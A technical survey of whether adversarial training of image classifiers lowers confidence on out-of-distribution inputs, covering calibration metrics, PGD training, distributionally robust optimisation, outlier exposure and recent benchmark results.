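# Adversarial training and confidence on out-of-distribution inputs

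## Confidence, out-of-distribution inputs and training for the worst case

An image classifier gives a picture one label from a fixed list, along with a number between 0 and 1 that users tend to read as the probability that the label is right. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and two of their failures have been studied extensively. First, someone who knows the network can change the label by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Second, networks give confident labels to pictures that belong to none of their classes, such as random noise, or a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Such pictures are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs because they come from a different source than the training data.

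Adversarial training is the usual defence against adversarial examples. At each step it searches near every training picture for the version that the network handles worst, then adjusts the network on that version. Adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs can both make a network confident when it shouldn't be, so one might hope that adversarial training would help with both. Whether it does depends a good deal on what is measured and on which inputs, so the definitions matter more here than usual. The research began with image classifiers and has since reached the reward models that grade language models' answers.

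### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ real numbers, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Because they sum to 1, confidence is at least $1/K$, which is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred. Confidence depends on the size of the logits as well as their order. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises confidence to 0.87 without changing the label.

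A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure the mismatch they sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare, within each bin $B_m$, the average confidence with the share of correct labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

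$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 60 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while another 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 60% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were more confident than they were accurate. A network that already labels nearly all its training pictures correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident about them, and large networks had enough capacity to do this. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data, which changes the confidences but not the predicted labels. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image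 classifiers, especially those that do not use convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) is also known to be sensitive to the choice of bins and, when the test set is small, to its size.

### Inputs that have no correct label

ECE is computed from the accuracy within each bin, and accuracy requires a correct label. A noise image given to a classifier of animals and vehicles has no correct label, so ECE is undefined for such inputs.

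One way to define calibration on OOD inputs is to count every prediction on them as wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this for test sets that were half in-distribution and half OOD images. Accuracy on the OOD half is then zero by definition, so the calibration gap equals the confidence. But with $K$ classes, the highest softmax probability cannot fall below $1/K$, so even an ideal classifier would show an error on that half. Hendrycks et al. therefore also tried rescaling the confidence $p$ to $(p - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$, which maps its lowest possible value to zero.

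Most methods directly train the classifier to give each of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$ on an input that belongs to none of them. A classifier with no "none of these" option must divide all its probability among the known classes, and the uniform distribution favours none of them. The matching training loss is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. It is smallest exactly when all the $p_k$ are equal. One can also add a "none of these" class, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that this detected out-of-distribution inputs less well.

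Good calibration on familiar pictures is almost no evidence that a network comes close to that target. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After temperature scaling, its ECE was an excellent 1.0%. But its mean maximal confidence (MMC), the average confidence over a set of test pictures, was 62.0% on several OOD collections, where the target is 10%.

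### Three measurements that come apart

Claims that a method "improves uncertainty" may concern any of three quantities.

Calibration under shift concerns pictures that still belong to the known classes but were taken under changed conditions, such as with a different scanner, at another hospital or with a new tissue stain. The labels stay valid, so ECE is well defined. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks to compare remedies. Adding a few unrelated pictures (photographs of textures) to the data used to fit a calibration method made the method work better under shift, but often worsened calibration on unshifted data. Deliberate exposure to unrelated pictures can therefore help calibration under shift, but handling unrelated inputs and staying calibrated under shift remain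 different goals.

MMC measures how confident a model is on out-of-distribution inputs, where lower is better. Low confidence on these inputs matters whenever a system acts on the probability itself, for instance by calling in a human when the probability is below 0.7.

Ranking is about whether foreign inputs get lower confidence than familiar ones, whatever the actual values. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn familiar input gets higher confidence than a randomly drawn foreign one; 0.5 is chance. Researchers often also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95). Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the foreign inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as foreign. Other papers treat the familiar inputs as the positives, so FPR95 figures are comparable only if they use the same convention.

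A classifier can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another. One that gives 0.99 to every familiar picture and 0.98 to every foreign one has a perfect AUROC, though its confidence on the foreign pictures is far too high. One that gives 0.3 to everything has a low MMC but an AUROC of 50%, which is no better than chance. AUROC can also fall below chance. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of everyday objects, and tested it on Gaussian noise. The AUROC was 33.7%, so the network was usually more confident about noise than about real photographs.

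### What "far from the training data" can mean

"Far" is used loosely in this literature, and a result about one kind of distance does not transfer to another.

Mathematically, a point can lie at any distance from the data. An input $x$ can be multiplied by 10, by 1,000 or by any larger number, and the logits can grow with it. Augustin and colleagues note that networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, the function $\max(0,t)$) are provably overconfident far from the training data. Cameras don't produce such inputs, however, because pixel values have a lowest and a highest level, usually rescaled to 0 and 1. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that most work on image attacks keeps the altered picture inside that range. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, so two valid pictures are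 at most √3072, about 55, apart in Euclidean distance.

Noise inside the valid range is far from photographs in a weaker sense, because its distance from them is bounded. If every value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected squared distance to any given photograph is at least 3072/12, or 256, so the noise is typically 16 or more away. This is still much larger than the changes that adversarial training considers. A common limit on CIFAR-10 is 8 steps on the 0–255 scale for every colour value, and a perturbation that uses the full allowance everywhere moves the picture by only about 1.7.

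Pictures with different content can be close in Euclidean distance, as photographs of a lamp and a cup on white backgrounds may be. Two pictures that differ by 0.5 in a tenth of their values and agree elsewhere are about 9 apart, closer than either is to noise. Researchers call out-of-distribution inputs near-OOD when they resemble the training data and far-OOD when they plainly do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 (photographs of a hundred other classes) is near-OOD, while digits and noise are far-OOD. This distinction is a judgement about content, and Euclidean distance is a poor guide to it.

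### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ small over training pictures $x$ with labels $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximum inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

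Here $S$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, typically all those whose max-norm (the largest change $\delta$ makes to any pixel value) is at most a radius $\epsilon$. If the weights make the quantity above nearly zero, then no allowed perturbation of a typical picture fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of labelled pictures from the training distribution.

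For a deep network nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss:

1. Start at a random point within the allowed distance of the training picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it makes the loss worse.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
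4. Project back into the allowed set. For a max-norm limit, this means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original, and to the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps, keep the original label, and update the weights on the result.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used $\epsilon = 8$ and 7 steps of size 2. A pixel with value 120 can then range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first step moves it to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection cuts to 128. It stays at 128 for the remaining steps.

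Training against a weak version of this search can leave a network vulnerable to stronger attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step of size $\epsilon$, whereas PGD takes several small ones. A wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of such examples correctly but 0.0% of those found by PGD, so it had learned to resist only the attack used in training. With PGD training, the same architecture was 45.8% accurate against a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 3.5% after ordinary training. PGD training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%.

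PGD finds only local maxima, so a much worse point could exist elsewhere in the neighbourhood. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The end points were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attackers will not do much better.

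### A linear example

A linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, is simple enough to do the whole calculation by hand. Let the weights be $w = (2, -1)$, the input $x = (1, 0.5)$ and its label +1. The margin $w \cdot x$ is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, is 0.201.

If an attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.1, the most damaging change is to lower the coordinate with the positive weight and raise the one with the negative weight. This gives $x' = (0.9, 0.6)$ and a margin of 1.2. The loss rises to 0.263, and the confidence in the correct class drops from 0.82 to 0.77. In general, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times the 1-norm of $w$ (the sum of the absolute weights), which here is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. One step of FGSM would find this point exactly, because the loss of a linear classifier always rises in the same direction.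 In deep networks the direction changes along the way, so the search takes several steps.

The objective in this example has no term that penalizes confidence on inputs far from the data. As long as the worst-case margin is positive, making the weights larger lowers the worst-case loss. Doubling $w$ raises the margin from 1.2 to 2.4 and lowers the loss from 0.263 to 0.087. But it also raises the confidence in class +1 at a foreign point such as $(0, -1)$, well outside the allowed neighbourhood of $x$. The margin there goes from 1 to 2, and the confidence from 0.73 to 0.88. The classifier has become more robust by the measure it trains on, and also more confident about an input that has nothing to do with the data. A deep network might still become more cautious on foreign inputs as a side effect of learning different features, but only experiments can show whether it does.

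### Why training uses the gradient at the worst point

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it changes when they do. The procedure so far does not account for this change, and one might expect the gradient of the worst-case loss to need a correction for it.

Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, says when it does not. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss at perturbation $\delta$ and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} g(\theta,\delta)$ for the worst-case loss. The theorem requires the set $S$ to be non-empty and compact (for perturbations of a picture, closed and bounded), $g$ to be differentiable in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, and that gradient to vary continuously with $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. If a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

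$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

So one finds the worst point, treats it as an ordinary training example, and takes the usual gradient. The linear example meets all the conditions. The gradient of the loss at $x'$ is about (−0.208, −0.139), and a step of size 1 against it changes the weights to (2.208, −0.861). The strongest attack now leaves a margin of 1.47, and the worst-case loss falls from 0.263 to 0.207.

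Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks violate the conditions. ReLUs have a kink at zero, so the loss is not continuously differentiable, and PGD finds only an approximate maximiser. They answer that training will practically never land on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so the step still makes progress against that set. A poor inner search is the more serious problem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can send the outer step in the wrong direction when the inner solution is far from optimal, and notes that practitioners commonly stop the search early anyway.

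The textbook account also contains an error. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that the negative gradient at any one maximiser, if it is not zero, is a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The corollary can fail when perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose two perturbations tie, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). A step against (1, 0) lowers the loss at the first perturbation but raises it twice as fast at the second, so the worst-case loss rises, however small the step. Some directions, such as (−0.1, −1), lower both losses, but finding one requires both gradients.

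It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues built a method that uses the theorem correctly, and networks trained with it gained robustness faster early in training. But plain PGD training still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling activations during training), and they say current theory cannot explain why. The justification for adversarial training is mostly that it works against the attacks it trains on.

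### Worst-case distributions

In the methods described so far, the attacker perturbs each picture separately, within a fixed radius. Distributionally robust optimisation instead lets the attacker choose a whole new data distribution, as long as it stays close to the original. At first sight this looks better suited to OOD inputs, since it deals directly with changes of distribution.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance. Picture the training distribution as a heap of sand. Moving a grain from $z_0$ to $z$ has a cost $c(z,z_0)$, for example the squared Euclidean distance, and the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of reshaping one into the other. The attacker may choose any distribution $P$ within a budget $\rho$ of the original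 $P_0$, and training minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\, W_c(P,P_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)]$$

A search over all distributions sounds hopeless, but a duality result reduces it to a search around single points. In place of a fixed budget, Sinha and colleagues charge the attacker a price $\gamma$ per unit of cost, and the loss at each training point becomes

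$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_{z}\,\bigl\{\ell(\theta;z) - \gamma\, c(z,z_0)\bigr\}$$

The algorithm draws a training example, perturbs it by gradient ascent on this penalised loss (15 steps in the paper's experiments), and updates the weights using the perturbed example. This is adversarial training with a penalty on the distance from the original example instead of a hard limit.

The penalty provides a guarantee that PGD training lacks. If the loss is smooth in the input and $\gamma$ is large enough, the penalised loss has a single peak and gradient steps reach it quickly. Sinha and colleagues can then compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss for the underlying population as well as the training set. But a large $\gamma$ means a small perturbation budget. They promise robustness only to small or moderate perturbations, and for large ones, where the single peak disappears, their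 method did worse than the alternatives.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a Wasserstein ball contains distributions that put weight on points outside the training data, whereas balls built from f-divergences (another family of distances between distributions) are useful when the set of possible points is fixed. They describe this as robustness to unseen data "in a sense", but unseen inputs can be close to the training data, and a typical budget barely reaches foreign ones. A budget of $\rho = 0.25$ on the average squared distance is enough to move every CIFAR-10 picture by 0.5, a typical radius for adversarial training in the Euclidean norm. Turning a photograph into uniform noise requires a squared distance of at least about 256, so the whole budget could do this to fewer than one picture in a thousand. Under the penalised version, the move happens only if it raises the loss by more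 than 256$\gamma$, which a large $\gamma$ rules out.

If the attacker did move one picture that far, the picture would keep its label, because Sinha and colleagues set the cost of changing a label to infinity, as one must when defending against perturbations of the picture alone. When a photograph of a cat ends up as noise, training then pushes the network to call the noise a cat. A bigger ball would therefore not solve the problem, because it would train the network to be confident where its confidence should be low. Both the min-max objective and its distributional version lack a target of $1/K$ for inputs that belong to no class.

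### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues supply that target in the most direct way available. Their method, outlier exposure, trains on a second collection of pictures that belong to none of the classes (the outliers) and adds a term that pulls the predictions on them towards uniform:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k \log p_k(x)\Bigr]$$

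The training objective has no inner maximum, and the inputs are not perturbed. For their CIFAR classifiers, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures scraped from the web, and removed everything that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and fine-tuned already trained networks for ten epochs. None of the out-of-distribution test datasets appeared in training, so the results measure whether low confidence on one kind of out-of-distribution image generalizes to other kinds.

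For a CIFAR-10 classifier, with confidence as the score, it did (all figures in per cent):

| Foreign test pictures | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 94.7 | 99.6 | 14.4 | 0.7 |
| Random values of −1 or 1 | 79.9 | 99.8 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.8 | 98.4 | 28.8 | 4.8 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 87.8 | 96.2 | 47.5 | 17.3 |
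| CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 | 43.5 | 28.0 |

The error rate rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. In the comparison by Augustin and colleagues, outlier exposure also cut a CIFAR-10 network's MMC on out-of-distribution images from 62.0% to 31.9%. Its ECE on in-distribution images rose from 1.0% to 2.9%, which is another sign that MMC and ECE measure different things.

The choice of outliers mattered a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training pictures with added noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Synthetic pictures from a generative network, placed near the boundary between classes, helped much less than real photographs. Variety mattered more than quantity. Around 50,000 web pictures did nearly as well as the larger set, while a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers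 hardly improved. This is relevant to adversarial training because its extra examples are all small alterations of pictures the network already has.

Outlier exposure helps little when out-of-distribution inputs resemble the in-distribution data. It raised AUROC from 75.4% to 75.7% for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, and from 61.5% to 63.1% for a classifier of 365 scene types tested on 69 other types. Training on web images apparently teaches a network what a random photograph looks like, which is little help in telling one kind of scene from another.

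It also has the weakness that adversarial training was designed to fix. The uniform target applies only at the outliers themselves, and Augustin and colleagues report that searching a small ball around an out-of-distribution image again finds confident predictions. Several later methods address this by applying the inner maximization to the outliers too.

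## What standard adversarial training does to confidence

In standard adversarial training, any change in confidence on out-of-distribution inputs is a side effect. There was some reason to expect the change to be good, because a network that resists small perturbations has to change its output slowly around the training images, and a smoother network might also avoid extreme confidence further away.

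### Adversarial examples in deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) was an early test of this idea. Its method trains several networks (five by default) from different random starting weights and averages their predicted probabilities. Each network trains with a proper scoring rule, which is a loss, such as cross-entropy, whose average is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The method also trains on adversarial examples to smooth the predictions.

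For each training picture $x$ with label $y$, the method takes one FGSM step to a perturbed picture $x'$ and minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\ell(\theta, x, y) + \ell(\theta, x', y)$$

The step is 1% of the input range, or 2.55 on the 0–255 scale. This is much milder than the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, who used a radius of 8 and trained only on perturbed images.

Smoothing here means keeping the label's probability high throughout a small neighbourhood of the picture. Smoothing in every direction would be ideal, but a picture with $D$ values has $2^D$ combinations of raising or lowering each value, which is too many to try. Adversarial training uses the gradient to choose a combination that should raise the loss, because a random one may not. This spreads confidence in the label only a short way outwards from the training pictures.

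Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then compared the method with and without the adversarial examples. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the examples improved both accuracy and the quality of the predicted probabilities at every ensemble size, and they did better than random perturbations. On SVHN, a set of house numbers, they helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. On ten regression datasets, where the network predicts a number and a variance, they made no significant difference overall. On the naval propulsion dataset, one of the ten, they worsened the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) from −5.65 to −4.08.

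In the test closest to out-of-distribution confidence, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed pictures of letters to networks trained on MNIST digits. They measured the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the probabilities are uniform. Adding networks to the ensemble raised entropy on the letters considerably. When the networks were also trained on adversarial examples, the peak of the entropy histogram moved up slightly faster as the ensemble grew. This is a small effect on an easy, far-OOD test, and the evidence is a visual comparison of histograms. Most of the rise in entropy came from the ensemble, and they marked the adversarial step as optional.

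### Robust models are less confident when wrong

Stronger adversarial training has a more visible effect. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared each of 71 adversarially trained models with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The robust models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for models that withstand strong attacks. The comparison covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes), but only five of the robust models were for ImageNet.

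The robust models were consistently less overconfident on both unaltered and attacked pictures, as measured by average confidence on wrong predictions. But they were not always better calibrated, especially on unaltered pictures.

Both findings can hold because overconfidence here means average confidence on wrong predictions, which is different from calibration error. A classifier that always reports 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its average confidence on wrong predictions is 0.8. If it always reported 0.3 with the same accuracy, it would be much less overconfident but badly calibrated. Four of the CIFAR-10 models, built on two unusual designs, show something similar. One design normalises the network's features and weights, and the other combines three pretrained networks. Both gave low confidence on right and wrong predictions alike, with or without adversarial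 training, but were not necessarily better calibrated.

Grabinski and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.67 for ordinary models and 0.19 for robust ones on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The 0.67 cannot be the usual ECE, because most of the ordinary models are about 95% accurate and very confident, so their confidence can exceed their accuracy by only about 0.05. The paper's formula has a free exponent, and a large exponent brings the result close to the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin, which may explain why the figures are so high.

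The pairs also differ in more than the use of attacks, since some robust models had extra training data and most were less accurate than their partners. One wide CIFAR-10 network was 95.1% accurate after ordinary training, while an adversarially trained version reached 89.7%. A network that makes about twice as many mistakes should be less confident. The robust network's confidence was also a slightly worse guide to its mistakes. The probability that a correct prediction gets higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.88 for the robust network and 0.93 for the ordinary one.

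Grabinski and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10-C, which applies noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions to the test pictures while leaving the labels valid. The robust models were again much less overconfident. It is less clear whether their confidence was better at distinguishing mistakes from correct predictions. It was better on average but worse on corruptions that change the colours, such as fog, brightness and contrast, and Grabinski and colleagues describe the robust and non-robust models as equally able to make this distinction. All of these tests use pictures that belong to a known class, so they don't show how the models behave on pictures outside those classes.

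### Easily attacked pictures and label smoothing

Attacks can also show where an ordinary network is overconfident. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that alters the predicted label of each test picture. They then sorted the pictures by this distance into ten equal groups. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, average confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally larger for easily attacked pictures and close to zero for the hardest to attack. However, the most easily attacked ImageNet group was fairly well calibrated, which Qin and colleagues tentatively attributed to more training data and less overfitting.

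A picture that is easy to attack lies close to the boundary between two classes, where a network should be unsure. Ordinary networks are often confident there anyway. Qin and colleagues used this to decide how much certainty to ask for on each training picture. Their method builds on label smoothing, which replaces the usual target (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest) with a softer one. With $Z$ classes and a smoothing amount $\epsilon_r$, the correct class gets $1-\epsilon_r+\epsilon_r/Z$ and every other class gets $\epsilon_r/Z$. (This $\epsilon_r$ has nothing to do with the perturbation radius.)

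Each of the ten groups $r$ has its own smoothing amount. After every training epoch, the method compares confidence with accuracy on validation pictures of similar robustness, and adjusts the target $\tilde p_r$ for the correct class:

$$\tilde p_r \leftarrow \tilde p_r - \alpha\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}_r - \mathrm{acc}_r\bigr)$$

Suppose a group's target is 0.95, its validation confidence is 0.90, its accuracy is 0.80, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target then drops to 0.94. With ten classes, $\epsilon_r$ becomes 0.067, and each wrong class gets a target of about 0.007. Over many epochs, images on which the network is overconfident get softer targets.

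The network trains only on unaltered pictures, and the attacks serve only to sort them. So this is not adversarial training, but it does use adversarial examples to set an explicit target for lower confidence. On unaltered test pictures it cut ECE from 2.5% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.1% to 2.3% on CIFAR-100. On corrupted pictures, averaged over the types of corruption, ECE was as follows (in per cent):

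| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Label smoothing, fixed amount | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups sorted by robustness | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Ensemble with robustness-based smoothing fitted to its averaged predictions | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The attacks contribute substantially on CIFAR-10-C and modestly on ImageNet-C, as the difference between one group and ten shows. On ImageNet-C, a plain ensemble does better than any single network.

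Qin and colleagues also tested a near-OOD case, giving CIFAR-100 images to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their method reached an AUROC of 88.5%, against 83.2% with standard label smoothing. However, Hendrycks and colleagues' ordinary network reached 87.9% on the same pair of datasets. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but the method may mostly avoid a drop in AUROC that standard label smoothing causes.

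### Detection gets worse as the radius grows

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. It tests 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. Each detector computes a score from the already trained network, and the simplest score is the network's confidence. The eight OOD test sets range from classes similar to ImageNet's to digits, clothing and synthetic images.

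Across all the networks, accuracy said almost nothing about detection, with a rank correlation of 0.04. But up to the 76.2% accuracy of the original ResNet-50, detection improved with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Adversarially trained networks make up most of this lower range. The more strongly they had trained against perturbations, the less accurate they were and the worse they detected foreign inputs. These are some of the individual results from the supplement (in per cent, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and test sets):

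| Perturbation radius in training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same set-up, no perturbation) | 75.9 | 3.5 | 88.9 |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | 73.2 | 1.6 | 87.5 |
| Euclidean, 1 | 70.5 | 3.4 | 86.0 |
| Euclidean, 3 | 62.9 | 9.1 | 79.9 |
| Euclidean, 5 | 56.2 | 12.7 | 74.5 |
| Max-norm, 0.5 steps of 255 | 73.8 | 1.2 | 87.3 |
| Max-norm, 1 step | 72.1 | 2.8 | 85.9 |
| Max-norm, 2 steps | 69.1 | 4.8 | 83.4 |
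| Max-norm, 4 steps | 63.9 | 8.9 | 80.3 |
| Max-norm, 8 steps | 54.6 | 13.3 | 70.6 |

Adversarial training at the smallest perturbation radii shown improved an ordinary network's calibration on in-distribution images but made it slightly worse at detecting out-of-distribution ones. At large radii, both calibration and detection got worse.

These figures appear to conflict with the calibration results of Grabinski and colleagues. Their ImageNet models included a ResNet-50 with 63.9% accuracy, apparently the same one as in the row for 4 steps. They report a lower ECE for it than for an ordinary ResNet-50, while Krumpl and colleagues report a much higher one, 8.9% against 3.5%. The two groups most likely computed different quantities and called both ECE.

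Lost accuracy explains only a small part of the decline in detection. Detectors tend to mistake misclassified familiar pictures for foreign ones, so lower accuracy makes detection worse. Averaged over networks and detectors, AUROC was roughly 10 points lower for misclassified familiar pictures than for correctly classified ones. When the max-norm radius rose from 0 to 8, an extra 21% of the familiar pictures were misclassified. A 10-point drop on those pictures would lower overall AUROC by about 2 points, but it fell by 18. Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only correctly classified pictures.

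The relationship was steep for detectors based on confidence but modest for some detectors based on distances between the network's internal features. The robust networks may therefore still encode which inputs are out-of-distribution, but in a way their softmax probabilities reflect poorly. All these scores are for unperturbed test images. Under attack, the detection scores of adversarially trained classifiers fall much further.

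### Why lower confidence need not separate anything

Krumpl and colleagues observe that adversarial training compresses the logit margins, the gaps between the largest logit and the others. The training objective may explain this. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so training on attacked pictures favours confidence that matches the accuracy on attacked pictures. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, was about half as accurate on attacked pictures as on unaltered ones. A robust network gives similar outputs for a picture and its attacked version, so its confidence cannot easily match both accuracies, and it ends up underconfident on unaltered pictures.

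This would also explain the calibration column in the table. A small radius lowers confidence slightly, which improves calibration in a network that started out overconfident, but a large radius lowers confidence too far. The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Standard adversarial training can raise or lower confidence far from the training data, where the loss sets no target. In experiments by Augustin and colleagues, it lowered mean OOD confidence from 62.0% to 55.8% for a CIFAR-10 classifier but raised it from 61.5% to 67.1% for one trained on SVHN.

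Even when confidence falls on foreign inputs, detection may not improve. A two-class classifier might have a margin of 4 on a familiar picture and 2 on a foreign one, which gives confidences of 0.98 and 0.88. If training halves both margins, the confidences fall to 0.88 and 0.73, but the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. If training halves only the familiar picture's margin, both confidences are 0.88, and confidence no longer separates the two pictures. This second outcome is a real possibility because the training objective acts directly only on familiar pictures. To improve the ranking, training would have to lower margins more on foreign inputs than on familiar ones.

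### Pretrained models start from a different place

Most of these comparisons use ordinary networks that were already overconfident, but some newer image models are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older types. The recent models, which had extensive pretraining and stronger regularisation, were more accurate on ImageNet but underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%. This differs from what Minderer and colleagues had found earlier, that accuracy and calibration were improving together.

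The order reverses under distribution shift. On ImageNet-C, which has 19 corruptions at five levels of severity, Hekler and colleagues found that ECE rose with severity for the older models and fell for the recent ones. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points for the older models and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent ones.

Much of this apparent robustness comes from one error cancelling another. Shift lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so a model that starts out underconfident becomes better calibrated before it becomes overconfident. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removes this benefit. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on unshifted pictures from 9.4% to 1.6%, but on the two most severe levels of corruption, it left EVA's ECE 1.8 and 3.4 points higher than with no correction. The same effect may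 explain some of adversarially trained models' good results on corrupted pictures, since they are also underconfident on clean ones.

Adversarial training lowers confidence, so it helps calibration when a network is too confident, but it would probably worsen calibration on clean inputs for a model like ConvNeXt. This is a prediction, because Hekler and colleagues did not test adversarial training. Their ImageNet results also do not hold for all datasets. On four medical imaging datasets, calibration depended more on the type of architecture, and convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation.

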